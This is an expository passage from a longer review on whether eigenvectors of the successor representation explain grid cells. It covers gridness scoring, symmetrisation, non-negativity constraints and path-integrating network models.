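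The derivation also works in reverse, as Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, show. If Mv = μv, multiplying both sides by (I − γT) gives v = μ(v − γTv), which rearranges to

Tv = [(1 − 1/μ) / γ] v

M therefore has no eigenvectors that T lacks.

We can check the formula on the three-position corridor. One random step turns the pattern (1, 0, −1) into (½, 0, −½), so λ = ½. With γ = 0.9, the formula gives 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82, the same eigenvalue we got by multiplying out M.

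The discount factor γ appears only in the eigenvalue, which is the pattern's weight in M. Learners that look one second ahead and 20 seconds ahead therefore have the same patterns and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, point out that a single set of grid cells could therefore support predictions over many different horizons.

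### A room with 100 states

Take a square room with 10 × 10 states, where x and y each run from 0 to 9. The agent moves left, right, up or down with equal probability, and if a wall is in the way it stays put. (Stachenfeld and colleagues arranged their states in a triangular lattice, but a square one makes the algebra easier.)

Consider a single row of the room first. Averaging the two neighbours of a point on a cosine wave gives back the same wave, multiplied by a constant:

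½ cos(θ(x − 1)) + ½ cos(θ(x + 1)) = cos θ · cos(θx)

At a wall, one neighbour is missing. The agent stays put instead of moving there, so the end position's own value replaces the missing neighbour's. This is equivalent to placing a copy of the end position just beyond the wall. A cosine satisfies this condition if it has a crest or a trough at the wall, half a step beyond the last position. To do so at both walls, a whole number of half-waves must fit into the row. If j is that number, the wave is cos(πj(x + ½)/10), with j running from 0 to 9.

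In two dimensions, the eigenvectors are products of one wave in each direction:

v(x, y) = cos(πj(x + ½)/10) · cos(πk(y + ½)/10)

λ = ½ [cos(πj/10) + cos(πk/10)]

There are ten choices of j and ten of k, which gives all 100 eigenvectors. When k = 0, the map consists of j + 1 parallel stripes, alternately positive and negative. When neither number is zero, it is a checkerboard with j + 1 blocks in one direction and k + 1 in the other. The weights in M for some of these patterns are:

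| Pattern (j, k) | Appearance | λ | Weight, γ = 0.9 | Weight, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Flat | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| (1, 0) | Two stripes | 0.976 | 8.2 | 29.2 |
| (1, 1) | 2 × 2 checkerboard | 0.951 | 6.9 | 17.1 |
| (2, 2) | 3 × 3 checkerboard | 0.809 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| (5, 5) | 6 × 6 checkerboard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (9, 9) | 10 × 10 checkerboard | −0.951 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight of the two broad stripes by about 3.6 but the weight of the 3 × 3 checkerboard by only 1.4. The weights of the finest patterns hardly change. A simulated place field is a weighted sum of these patterns, so raising γ, which lengthens the prediction horizon, makes the field broader.

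Firing rates can't be negative, so Stachenfeld and colleagues set every negative value in an eigenvector to zero. But the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, as Machado and colleagues note, because if v is an eigenvector then so is −v. The choice of sign can change the number of firing fields. For example, the 3 × 3 checkerboard has five positive blocks, arranged like the dots on the five of a die, so it becomes a cell with five firing fields. With its sign flipped, it becomes a cell with four, one at the middle of each wall.

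### Ties between patterns

The formula for λ doesn't change when j and k swap places. Two stripes running north to south therefore have the same eigenvalue as two stripes running east to west. If v and w share an eigenvalue λ, then for any numbers a and b

T(av + bw) = aλv + bλw = λ(av + bw)

so every mixture of them is an eigenvector too, and none has a better claim than the others to be the "real" one.

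The eigenvectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have three stripes. Their sum is high in the corners and low in the middle. Flipping its sign and setting negative values to zero leaves a single diamond-shaped field in the centre of the room. The difference between the two eigenvectors has one field against each of two opposite walls. The same eigenvalue can therefore produce stripes, one central field or a pair of fields at the walls, depending on the mixture.

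Most patterns in a square room are tied like this. Only nine of the 100 have a unique eigenvalue, namely those with j = k, except for (5, 5). The pattern (5, 5) is in a nine-way tie because every pattern with j + k = 10 has λ = 0.

When eigenvalues tie, the mixtures the software returns depend on its algorithm and on rounding errors. Stachenfeld and colleagues used MATLAB's standard eigenvector function for most of their figures. A slight change to the room can break a tie. In a 10 × 11 room, the eigenvalues of (2, 0) and (0, 2) would be 0.905 and 0.921, and the software would return plain stripes. An analyst who wants to compare these maps with grid cells, for example by their gridness scores, therefore needs to say how the mixtures were chosen, because a good match might be due as much to the software as to the theory.

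### The Laplacian and PageRank

Mathematicians knew these patterns long before anyone compared them with neurons, and usually derive them from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are connected. One version is I − T. Applying it to a pattern gives the difference between each state's value and the average of its neighbours' values, which measures how bumpy the pattern is. This matrix has the same eigenvectors as T, but its eigenvalues are 1 − λ, so the smoothest patterns, which have the largest weights in M, have the smallest Laplacian eigenvalues.

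Network researchers already used the smoothest non-flat eigenvector to split a network at its narrowest point. In 2014, Stachenfeld and colleagues used this method to split a simulated building in two, then split each half again to separate its four rooms.

In reinforcement learning, Sridhar Mahadevan proposed in 2005 that agents could estimate values by combining the smoothest Laplacian eigenvectors, which he called proto-value functions. Machado and colleagues prove that proto-value functions are equivalent to the eigenvectors of M if the agent moves at random, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, and every move can be reversed. The proof uses a normalised version of the Laplacian, so if some states have more connections than others, each entry in an eigenvector of M must be multiplied by the square root of its state's number of connections. In the 10 × 10 room, every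 state has four moves, counting bumps into walls, so the two sets of patterns are identical.

*Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (2023) compares two algorithms that learn these patterns in simulated mazes. One recovers the eigenvectors themselves, while the other learns irregular-looking mixtures of eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. Unlike mixtures of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, these are not eigenvectors, so they have no eigenvalues to indicate their timescale.

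M itself also has a twin outside neuroscience. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, ranks web pages by how often a person clicking links at random would land on them. In the personalised version, the surfer keeps returning to a chosen page. Suppose that the surfer follows a link with probability γ and otherwise jumps back to the start. If π lists the share of time spent on each page and p has a 1 for the starting page and zeros elsewhere, then, writing both as rows,

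π = γπT + (1 − γ)p

π = (1 − γ)p(I − γT)⁻¹ = (1 − γ)pM

So π is the starting page's row of M, scaled to add up to 1. In the three-position corridor, the row for the left end is (4.36, 3.10, 2.54). Multiplying it by 0.1 shows that a surfer who jumps back to the left end 10% of the time spends about 44% of the time at the left end, 31% in the middle and 25% at the right end.

Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, proved this equivalence and suggested that it could explain why the hippocampus supports both navigation and memory. Some systems that retrieve documents for language models use personalised PageRank to find items several links away from a query, and Millidge suggests that the hippocampus might retrieve memories similarly. He also likens rewards to the pages that the surfer returns to. But a row of M gives the surfer's time on each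 page, while values combine its columns, so the two match only if the walk is symmetric or one of them uses the links in reverse.

### Waves without prediction

The waves don't even require a random walk. Imagine a row of positions and a table K that records how similar each position is to every other. Let the similarity be 1 for a position and itself, 0.5 for positions one step apart, 0.1 for two steps apart and zero beyond that. Now apply K to a cosine wave. The two positions at distance d from x contribute

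cos(θ(x − d)) + cos(θ(x + d)) = 2 cos(θd) · cos(θx)

which is the original wave times a number. Adding up all the contributions multiplies the wave by 1 + cos θ + 0.2 cos 2θ. In a row of ten positions, this comes to 2.2 for the flat pattern, 1.87 for the wave with j = 2 and 0.8 for the wave with j = 5.

A different fall-off with distance would change these numbers but not the waves, because the argument requires only that similarity depends on distance and is the same in both directions. If similarity also falls off smoothly, the broad waves get the largest weights. If the similarity that would extend past a wall folds back into the room, the cosines are still exact eigenvectors. If it is cut off instead, the patterns bend near the walls but still alternate across the floor.

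Dordek and colleagues simulated place cells with ordinary bell-shaped fields. The cells encoded the animal's position but no predictions. Their principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation in the cells' activity, also looked like grids. Stachenfeld and colleagues cite this work and say that these components are mathematically related to the eigenvectors of M.

Slow feature analysis, an older method, gives the same result. It finds the features of a data stream that change as slowly as possible over time. To rule out trivial answers, each feature must have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and be uncorrelated with the others. Seabrook and Wiskott show that a feature's average squared change from one moment to the next is then 2(1 − C), where C is the correlation between its successive values.

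For a random walk in the 10 × 10 room, C equals λ when the feature is an eigenvector of T, because the feature's expected value after one step is λ times its present value. The average squared change is therefore 0.05 for the two broad stripes and 0.38 for the 3 × 3 checkerboard. Ranking patterns by slowness gives the same order as ranking them by their weight in M, even though slow feature analysis has no reward or discount factor.

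*ReGraph* (2026) applies the same decomposition outside reward learning, to a model of the visual system. It treats the connections between locations in the model as an adjacency matrix and counts, in each layer, the grid-like patterns among the leading eigenvectors. The argument about similarity suggests caution in interpreting these counts. If nearby parts of an image have stronger connections than distant parts, some periodic patterns will appear whatever else the model has learned. An untrained network with the same local connections would be a useful baseline.

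Periodic eigenvectors therefore show that a system relates nearby places more strongly than distant ones, but not that it predicts anything. M also depends on the animal's habits, which make the eigenvectors harder to interpret.

### One-way habits

If the agent in the three-position corridor instead steps right 90% of the time and left 10%, again staying put when it hits a wall, the eigenvectors apart from the flat pattern are (27, 6, −1), with λ = 0.3, and (27, −12, 1), with λ = −0.3. The even waves have become lopsided, with their largest values at the left end, where the agent spends only 1% of its time.

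They are also no longer orthogonal. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives zero, which means that neither contains any of the other. The unbiased corridor's (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) are orthogonal, but the new pair gives 729 − 72 − 1 = 656. The sum becomes 729 − 648 − 81 = 0 when each product is weighted in proportion to the time the agent spends at that location, which is 1 : 9 : 81 from left to right.

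Despite the bias, these eigenvectors still contain only real numbers. Seabrook and Wiskott show that this is guaranteed if the walk is reversible, meaning that in the long run the agent makes each move as often as the opposite move. A walk in a closed corridor is reversible because the agent can't repeat a step to the right from the same position without first making the opposite step to the left.

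On a loop, an agent can return to where it started without retracing its steps. Suppose the agent always runs clockwise around a ring of four positions. One step turns the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0, −1, 0, 1). The wave has moved by one position, and the new pattern is not a multiple of the old one, so the old one is not an eigenvector. The eigenvectors that replace it contain the imaginary number i, the square root of −1. One of them is (1, i, −1, −i), with eigenvalue i, and its imaginary values are hard to interpret as firing rates.

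Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming a random walk. According to Seabrook and Wiskott, nearly every study that shows eigenvectors of M makes this assumption, sometimes without stating it, and the one exception they know of shows only the real parts. Stachenfeld and colleagues assumed a random walk for most of their simulated grid cells, although their place cells came from animals with a preferred direction.

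Others symmetrise the matrix, which means adjusting it so that both directions count equally. There are several ways to do this:

- Machado and colleagues average M with its transpose, the same table with its rows and columns swapped. In another analysis they simply discarded the imaginary parts, which made little difference in a simulated building with four rooms.
- Keck, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry and Generalization in Local Learning of Predictive Representations*, average the transition probabilities with those of the same walk played backwards.
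- Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, also average forward and backward transitions, to obtain features for a learning agent. They note that the factor 1/(1 − γλ) is then exact for the symmetrised walk but only approximate for the agent's original policy.

These methods all discard information about direction. On the ring, averaging the clockwise walk with its reverse gives the matrix for an agent that is equally likely to step either way, and starting from an anticlockwise walk gives the same matrix. Keck and colleagues found in simulations of a circular track that the symmetrised successor representation was the same whichever way the agent preferred to run.

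Symmetrising M removes the backward stretch that makes its columns a good match for place fields on one-way tracks. Awkwardly for the theory, researchers therefore compare grid cells with the eigenvectors of a different matrix from the one that best explains place cells.

Keck and colleagues offer a possible biological reason for having both the symmetrised and the directed M. Some experiments suggest that connections between neurons in CA3 strengthen when two cells fire close together in time, regardless of which fires first. In their model, this kind of learning rule produces the symmetrised M, while a rule that depends on firing order, applied to the connections from CA3 to CA1, produces the directed one. The model's CA3 fields shift backwards less than its CA1 fields, as they do in recordings from animals. If the model is right, CA3 is a more natural source than CA1 for the real-valued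 patterns that the theory attributes to grid cells.

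## Are the eigenvectors hexagonal, as grid cells are?

Most eigenvectors are not hexagonal. Those from the 10 × 10 room formed stripes and checkerboards, and when de Cothi and Barry scored simulated eigenvectors for hexagonal symmetry, the average score was below zero. But a few eigenvectors look like grid cells, so how strong the resemblance is depends on how researchers score the patterns and which ones they count.

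### The gridness score

The gridness score measures how much better a pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees than after a turn of 30. *Perineuronal nets stabilize the grid cell network* describes a typical procedure:

1. Slide the firing map across itself, as Hafting and colleagues did, to get its spatial autocorrelogram, which for a grid cell has six peaks around a central one.
2. Cut out a ring that contains the six peaks but not the central one, which would look much the same at any angle. The inner edge is at half the distance to the nearest of the six, and the outer edge is at one and a half times the distance to the furthest.
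3. Rotate the ring by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. Each time, calculate its correlation with the unrotated ring.
4. Take the lowest correlation at 60° and 120°, and subtract the highest correlation at 30°, 90° and 150°.

If r₆₀ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, and so on, then

gridness = min(r₆₀, r₁₂₀) − max(r₃₀, r₉₀, r₁₅₀)

Consider an idealised thin ring around which the values rise and fall smoothly n times, like a cosine wave. Its correlation with a copy turned by an angle α is cos(nα). A hexagonal lattice has six peaks around the ring, a checkerboard has four and a set of stripes has two, which gives these scores:

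| Pattern | r₃₀ | r₆₀ | r₉₀ | r₁₂₀ | r₁₅₀ | Gridness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagonal lattice | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Checkerboard | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Stripes | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Real rings have some width, so even an excellent grid cell scores less than 2. A perfect checkerboard scores below zero however wide the ring is. Its autocorrelogram looks the same after a turn of 90 degrees, so r₉₀ is 1, but it looks different after a turn of 60 degrees, so r₆₀ is less than 1 and the difference is negative.

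Laboratories calculate the grid score differently, so scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths* uses the best score from a series of rings with outer edges from 33 to 120 cm. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* uses the average correlation in each group of angles instead of the lowest in one group and the highest in the other.

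### How high a score is high enough?

A neuron that fires at random can get a positive score by luck, so experimenters shuffle the data to find out how high a score chance can produce. In *Large-scale two-photon calcium imaging in freely moving mice*, they shifted each cell's whole sequence of activity along the animal's path by a random interval of at least 30 seconds, moving whatever ran past the end of the session to the beginning. This kept the amount of activity and the bursts the same, but the activity no longer matched the places where it had occurred. They did this 1,000 times per cell and recalculated the score each time. A cell counted as a grid cell if its real score exceeded the level expected by chance.

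A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, which about one in 20 of the cells that have no real grid will pass by chance. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* required a cell to pass in two separate sessions, which would cut this to about one in 400 if chance passes in the two sessions are independent.

Passing shows only that a cell is more hexagonal than chance would make it. Even so, recorded grid cells rarely score below zero. In *Purely Translational Realignment in Grid Cell Firing Patterns Following Nonmetric Context Change*, experimenters calculated scores for about 100 cells and rejected only three because none of their scores exceeded zero. (They had presumably already picked these cells out as likely grid cells, since a random sample of entorhinal neurons would do much worse.)

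Simulated patterns may need a stricter baseline. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units of one well-known artificial network had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise maps. Smoothing turns noise into blobs of roughly equal size, and some arrangements of these happen to be nearly hexagonal.

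### The 2017 simulations

Stachenfeld and colleagues made several choices that could have affected how hexagonal their simulated grid cells looked.

The model's states form a triangular lattice, so an animal in the middle of the room can step in six directions, 60 degrees apart. This has little effect on broad patterns, so it does not build hexagons into them. Far from any wall, one random step multiplies a wave by the average of three cosines, one for each pair of opposite directions. For a wave ten steps long, this average is 0.9037 whether the wave runs along a step direction or halfway between two of them. On a square lattice, the average is 0.9045 along an axis and 0.9029 along a diagonal, so it varies more with direction than on the triangular lattice. The triangular lattice's six directions matter only for the finest patterns, whose waves are at most a few steps long.

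They also assumed a random walk. This keeps the waves regular, whereas the biased walk in the corridor made them lopsided, but it doesn't make hexagons more likely than squares. Stachenfeld and colleagues noted that the theory would predict that regions an animal visited more often take up more of the grid pattern.

Setting an eigenvector's negative values to zero is the choice most likely to favour hexagons, but only in patterns that are already nearly hexagonal. A hexagonal lattice is the sum of three equally strong waves, 60 degrees apart. Some checkerboards contain two of these waves, and setting their negative values to zero adds the third at about half the strength of the others. Doing the same to a square checkerboard does not make it any more hexagonal.

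To compare the orientation of the patterns with recordings, Stachenfeld and colleagues fitted an ellipse to the six autocorrelogram peaks nearest the centre and excluded any pattern that no ellipse could fit. Stripes are the most likely to be excluded, because their peaks lie in a straight line, so the orientation results probably describe the more grid-like patterns. They didn't apply this exclusion in their other comparisons with recordings.

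These choices did not produce hexagons reliably. Sorscher and colleagues summarise the 2017 paper's result as square grids in square rooms. Stachenfeld and colleagues conceded that in rectangular rooms an eigenvector's spacing can differ between the horizontal and vertical axes, while a real grid cell's spacing is about the same in every direction unless its surroundings change. They argued that the mismatch was not fundamental, because further constraints, such as forbidding negative values from the outset, could remove it.

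### Accidental hexagons

The spacing can be unequal because j and k, the numbers of half-waves in the two directions, are independent in the formula for the 10 × 10 room. In the pattern (6, 2), for example, each full block is three times as long as it is wide.

This freedom also occasionally produces a hexagonal pattern. If the blocks of a checkerboard are √3 (about 1.73) times as long as they are wide, each positive block has six equally distant positive neighbours, two in its own row and four along the diagonals. The centres of the positive blocks then form a perfect hexagonal lattice, even though the blocks themselves are stretched, and the pattern scores above zero.

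No two whole numbers have a ratio of exactly √3, but 5/3 and 7/4 come close. In the 10 × 10 room, eight of the 100 eigenvectors have a ratio within 10% of √3. Each of them has the same eigenvalue as its mirror image, so software may return a mixture of the two that is no longer hexagonal.

These near-hexagons also have little weight in M. The broadest of them, (5, 3), has a smaller eigenvalue than 35 other patterns. With γ = 0.9, its weight is 1.36, compared with 8.2 for the two broad stripes. This counts against the idea that grid cells are a compressed version of M, because the best compression would keep dozens of stripes and checkerboards before any near-hexagon.

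*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar explanation for networks that learn from simulated place cells. A finite box allows only certain waves. The longest ones run parallel to the walls, and combining them gives a square grid. Shorter waves have more possible directions, and sometimes six of them happen to form a hexagon.

In a square room, the eigenvectors are mostly not hexagonal, though some accounts of the theory suggest a closer resemblance to grid cells. In *Do grid codes afford generalization and flexible decision-making?*, Yu, Park and colleagues (2021) write that in an open field the eigenvectors spread out in a hexagonal pattern "according to the mathematics of packing". Packing explains why coins pushed together on a table form a hexagonal pattern, but nothing in the eigenvector equation makes firing fields round or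 keeps them equally far apart.

### Measuring the eigenvectors directly

De Cothi and Barry calculated gridness scores for 160 eigenvectors from each of two models, the standard SR and their own version built on boundary cells. Each eigenvector of the boundary-based matrix assigns weights to boundary cells rather than to places. To turn it into a firing map, they took the weighted sum of the cells' activity at each location and set negative totals to zero.

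They also measured two other properties of the simulated firing fields and compared them with published recordings. The first is ellipticity, which is 0 for a circular field and higher for a stretched one. The second is how much a cell's peak firing rate varies from field to field, expressed as the standard deviation divided by the mean. A cell with peaks of 5, 10 and 15 spikes per second in its three fields would have a variability of 0.5.

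| Measure (mean ± standard deviation) | Standard SR | Boundary-based SR | Recorded grid cells (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridness | −0.27 ± 0.60 | −0.28 ± 0.35 | Usually above 0 |
| Ellipticity of fields | 0.75 ± 0.25 | 0.59 ± 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Variability between fields | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.48 ± 0.11 | 0.58 |

The boundary-based model comes much closer to the recordings on the second and third measures, but it is no more hexagonal than the standard one. The standard SR has low variability because every crest of a cosine wave has the same height. De Cothi and Barry think that the greater variability of their model probably comes from learning through simulated experience and from the smooth firing of boundary cells. If so, the improvement comes more from the inputs and the training than from treating grid cells as eigenvectors of a predictive matrix.

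Few of the boundary-based eigenvectors exceeded a threshold set from shuffled data. The degrees of freedom in de Cothi and Barry's statistical tests imply that 14 of the 160 did so in a square room. If the threshold was the usual 95th percentile, about eight would have passed by chance.

The patterns that passed had an average gridness of 0.37, which is about what one would expect from the best 14 of 160 scores on a bell curve with the mean and spread in the table. The simulated grid cells therefore look like the top end of one broad range of patterns, with no sign of a separate hexagonal class. The threshold was also not always strict, since the patterns that passed in a trapezoidal room averaged only 0.10.

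### Two cells to a module

Dorrell and Whittington agree that many eigenvectors are bands or "amorphous blobs", especially in rooms that aren't square, and ask why only some should match grid cells. They also object that a simulated grid module has only two members, while a real one has thousands of cells, whose shifted lattices together cover every possible offset.

The number is two because a wave on a ring of positions with no walls generally shares its eigenvalue with just one other independent pattern, the same wave shifted by a quarter of its length. Every other shifted copy is a mixture of these two. For a random walk, a set of eigenvectors also has to be orthogonal. Two copies of a wave that differ by a twelfth of its length have a correlation of cos 30°, or 0.87, so they can't both belong to the set. A real grid-cell module contains many such near-duplicates, which would be wasteful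 if its purpose were to compress M.

Dorrell and Whittington argue that the duplicates instead make path integration simple. If one cell in a module is active and the animal moves 10 cm north, the next cell to fire should be the one whose lattice is shifted 10 cm north. Because the cells are shifted copies of one another, this rule works in every firing field. A pair of eigenvectors can't provide a separate cell for each small step.

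Another objection, noted by Dorrell and Whittington, is that clean grids emerge from the SR only if the policy is diffusive, like a random walk. Real rats have habits, yet their grid cells remain robustly hexagonal. The SR's dependence on habits helps it explain skewed place fields, but also predicts far larger distortions in grid cells than recordings show.

Dorrell and Whittington also ask how the theory could account for conjunctive grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire on a hexagonal lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. An eigenvector over places has a single value at each location, whichever way the animal is facing. States that included direction could in principle represent the difference, but the standard simulations don't use them.

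### Irregular cells in the entorhinal cortex

Stachenfeld and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They acknowledged that some of their eigenvectors were skewed or irregular, and predicted that these would correspond to the many entorhinal cells that don't meet the usual criterion for a grid cell.

Some cells fire in periodic patterns that are not hexagonal. In *How environment geometry affects grid cell symmetry*, Krupic, Bauza and colleagues (2014) report that most cells in the medial entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum fire in spatially periodic patterns, and that hexagonal grid cells are a subset of them. Some cells occasionally switched between hexagonal and non-hexagonal firing, which Krupic and colleagues take as a sign that one mechanism produces both.

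This is a fair reply to part of the criticism. Experimenters usually select grid cells before describing them, while de Cothi and Barry averaged over every eigenvector. An average over all the periodic cells in the entorhinal cortex would also be lower than one over grid cells alone, so a negative mean doesn't refute the theory by itself.

The reply that some real grid cells are irregular works less well for the hexagonal ones, because it doesn't explain why they come in modules, groups of cells with the same spacing and shifted copies of the same pattern. In the 10 × 10 room, the near-hexagonal eigenvectors are isolated cases such as (5, 3) and (7, 4), which have different spacings and no shifted copies.

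Irregular cells also don't specifically support the SR. Krupic and colleagues explain the range of patterns with a model in which place-like inputs compete with inputs from boundaries, without requiring the cells to predict anything. If any irregular pattern counts as evidence for the eigenvectors, their resemblance to grid cells is too easy to defend.

A better test would compare the irregular patterns with the ones the SR predicts. In a square room, the standard SR predicts stripes and blocks that line up with the walls, along with mixtures of patterns that share an eigenvalue. It also predicts that many cells will have different spacings along the two walls. If the irregular cells in recordings had these shapes in roughly the predicted proportions, the theory would account well for the entorhinal cells that aren't grid cells, but it would still need something more to explain grid cells.

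## What has to be added to get hexagonal grids?

Two changes turn the square patterns into hexagonal ones. The patterns must stay non-negative while they form, and the inputs must favour waves of one length. Neither change requires predictive inputs or produces a grid module. The leading explanation for modules is path integration.

### Forbidding negative values

Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016), in *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, simulated one output neuron that receives signals from 625 place cells while an agent wanders at random around a square arena. An agent that leaves the arena on one side re-enters on the other. Each connection gets stronger when its place cell and the output neuron are active together, and a correction stops the strengths from growing without limit. A neuron that learns this way is known to settle on the first principal component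 of its inputs, the pattern of connection strengths that makes its activity vary the most.

These patterns were square. Most real connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so Dordek and colleagues then set any connection that became negative to zero as the neuron learned, and the patterns became hexagonal. Averaged over about 1,500 simulations, gridness rose from 0.30 to 1.07. When they calculated the components directly, without simulating a neuron, it rose from 0.27 to 1.13. (These scores aren't directly comparable with de Cothi and Barry's.) The patterns became hexagonal even when the connections started as stripes or squares.

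Stachenfeld and colleagues also removed negative values, but only after calculating the eigenvectors. Here the rule applies during learning, so it affects which waves the neuron combines.

### Why three waves win

Suppose the inputs favour waves of one length. Because the learning rule holds the sum of the squared connection strengths at 1, the variance of the neuron's output depends on how much of the connection pattern consists of those waves. If negative strengths are allowed, the pattern can consist entirely of those waves, and their directions don't affect the variance.

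If negative values aren't allowed, the troughs have to be removed. One way is to add a constant that raises the whole pattern above zero, but the constant uses up budget without adding to the variance. A pattern with shallower troughs needs a smaller constant. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another have shallow troughs because wherever two of them are at their minimum of −1, the third is at its maximum of 1, so the sum is −1. The sum is lowest where each wave is at −0.5, which gives −1.5, while its highest value is 3.

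A wave of height 1 has a mean square of ½, so the sum of the three waves has a mean square of 1.5. Adding a constant 1.5 to that sum raises its mean square by 1.5² = 2.25, to 3.75. The favoured waves then account for 1.5/3.75 = 40% of the total.

It is cheaper to cut off everything below zero. The share of the budget on favoured waves then equals the fraction of the original pattern's squared values that came from above zero:

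| Pattern | Highest point | Lowest point | Share if lifted | Share if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1 | −1 | 33% | 50% |
| Two waves at right angles (squares) | 2 | −2 | 20% | 50% |
| Three waves at 60° (hexagons) | 3 | −1.5 | 40% | 64% |
| The same three waves upside down | 1.5 | −3 | 14% | 36% |

Dordek and colleagues prove that stripes and squares can't exceed 50%, because their troughs are exact copies of their crests. Their example of a hexagonal pattern reaches only 51%, though they note it may not be the best. The cut-off pattern in the table has a much wider margin. The last row also shows that the rule determines the pattern's sign, which is arbitrary for an eigenvector.

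### Why the inputs need a surround

Forbidding negative values did not produce hexagons with ordinary bell-shaped place fields. A bell-shaped field is a sum of waves, and longer waves contribute more to the sum. The flat pattern contributes the most, and it already has no negative values.

Dordek and colleagues therefore used inputs that average zero across the room. In one version, they subtracted a wider, shallower bell from each place field, so that a ring of suppressed activity (an inhibitory surround) encircled the active centre. If the two bells have widths σ₁ and σ₂, and k is 2π divided by the length of a wave, the strength of that wave in the input is proportional to

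exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

For the flat pattern, k = 0, so both terms are 1 and cancel. For very short waves, both terms are close to zero. The strength therefore peaks in between. If the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the peak is at k = 0.96/σ₁, a wavelength of about 6.5σ₁. The fields of a hexagonal lattice are slightly further apart than its rows, so the grid spacing is about 7.5σ₁. In the simulations, spacing rose with place-field width at almost exactly this rate. A σ₁ of 5 cm would give a spacing of 38 cm, close to the spacing of a rat's smallest grid module.

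Recorded place cells don't have such a surround, and Dorrell and Whittington regard this as one of the model's two main flaws. But Dordek and colleagues also got hexagons from plain bell-shaped fields. They did this by having the output neuron either respond to changes in place-cell activity instead of its level, or adapt by subtracting its own recent average. So the model needs some process that removes the average, but that process needn't take place in the place cells.

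*Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) describes a later model, a network that learns to reconstruct its place-cell inputs. Its grid scores were similar to those of non-negative principal components, but it also required pressure to keep activity sparse (few units active at a time). The hexagons disappeared if the modellers removed either that pressure or the rule against negative values.

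### What this does for the successor representation

Dordek and colleagues noted that the 2014 version of the SR theory gave square-like grids because it allowed negative values. Stachenfeld and colleagues accepted the point in 2017 and cited the result that requiring non-negative values can give hexagonal grids.

But forbidding negative values isn't enough to get hexagonal grids from the SR. M gives the flat pattern the largest weight, as bell-shaped place fields do, so the flat pattern is the best single non-negative summary of M. The SR therefore also needs something to suppress the longest waves. Subtracting a long-range M from a short-range one, with the rows of each scaled to add up to 1, would do this, but nothing in the theory requires it.

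The repair also removes an advantage of the theory, which was that one set of grid cells could serve every discount factor. A random step leaves the constant part of a non-negative hexagonal pattern unchanged but shrinks the waves, so the pattern changes shape and is no longer an eigenvector of M.

The model also doesn't produce convincing modules. Dordek and colleagues linked 50 output neurons in a chain, so that each learned from what the earlier ones had left unexplained. The hexagonal outputs fell into two groups whose spacings differed by a factor of about 1.4, close to the ratio in rats. They looked for a third group and found none, although they count at least five modules in rodents. The lattices also weren't shifted copies of one another. According to Dorrell and Whittington, models of this type produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, a mix that experimenters don't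 see within a real module.

### Networks trained to path-integrate

Another line of work started from the task of path integration. Researchers trained a recurrent network to report its position from a starting position and a stream of velocities, then mapped the firing of its internal units. If grid cells exist for path integration, such a network might develop them without being designed to.

Two papers in 2018 suggested that training a network to track position would produce grid-like units. Cueva and Wei trained networks to report x and y coordinates and found units with square grids. Banino and colleagues trained a larger system to report its position as the activity of simulated place cells, and described units with hexagonal firing. Sorscher and colleagues later found that these units were no more hexagonal than smoothed noise, and that the network couldn't track position outside its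 training arena. When the simulated animal passed through a gap where a wall had been, the units' activity usually froze at the values it had at the boundary.

Sorscher and colleagues then compared three architectures: a simple recurrent network, a version of Banino's system, and Dordek's network, which doesn't path-integrate at all. The results were the same in all three:

| Simulated place cells | Negative values allowed? | Patterns |
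|---|---|---|
| Broad fields, no surround | Yes | Square |
| Fields with an inhibitory surround | Yes | Irregular |
| Fields with an inhibitory surround | No | Hexagonal |

Sorscher and colleagues present this as a unified theory of why path-integrating circuits have hexagonal grids. But if a network that doesn't path-integrate gives the same three results, the shape of the lattice must come from the place-cell code and the rule against negative values. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already reported grids in a network with no memory, which learned to output its location from visual input. A high learning rate was enough to turn its hexagonal grids into square ones.

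### The critique and the replies

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested the claim in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. They counted a network as successful at path integration if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a gridness score above their threshold of 0.8.

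Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The 10% depends on which settings the researchers tried, so it is weak evidence of how likely a brain would be to develop grids. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have raised the figure.

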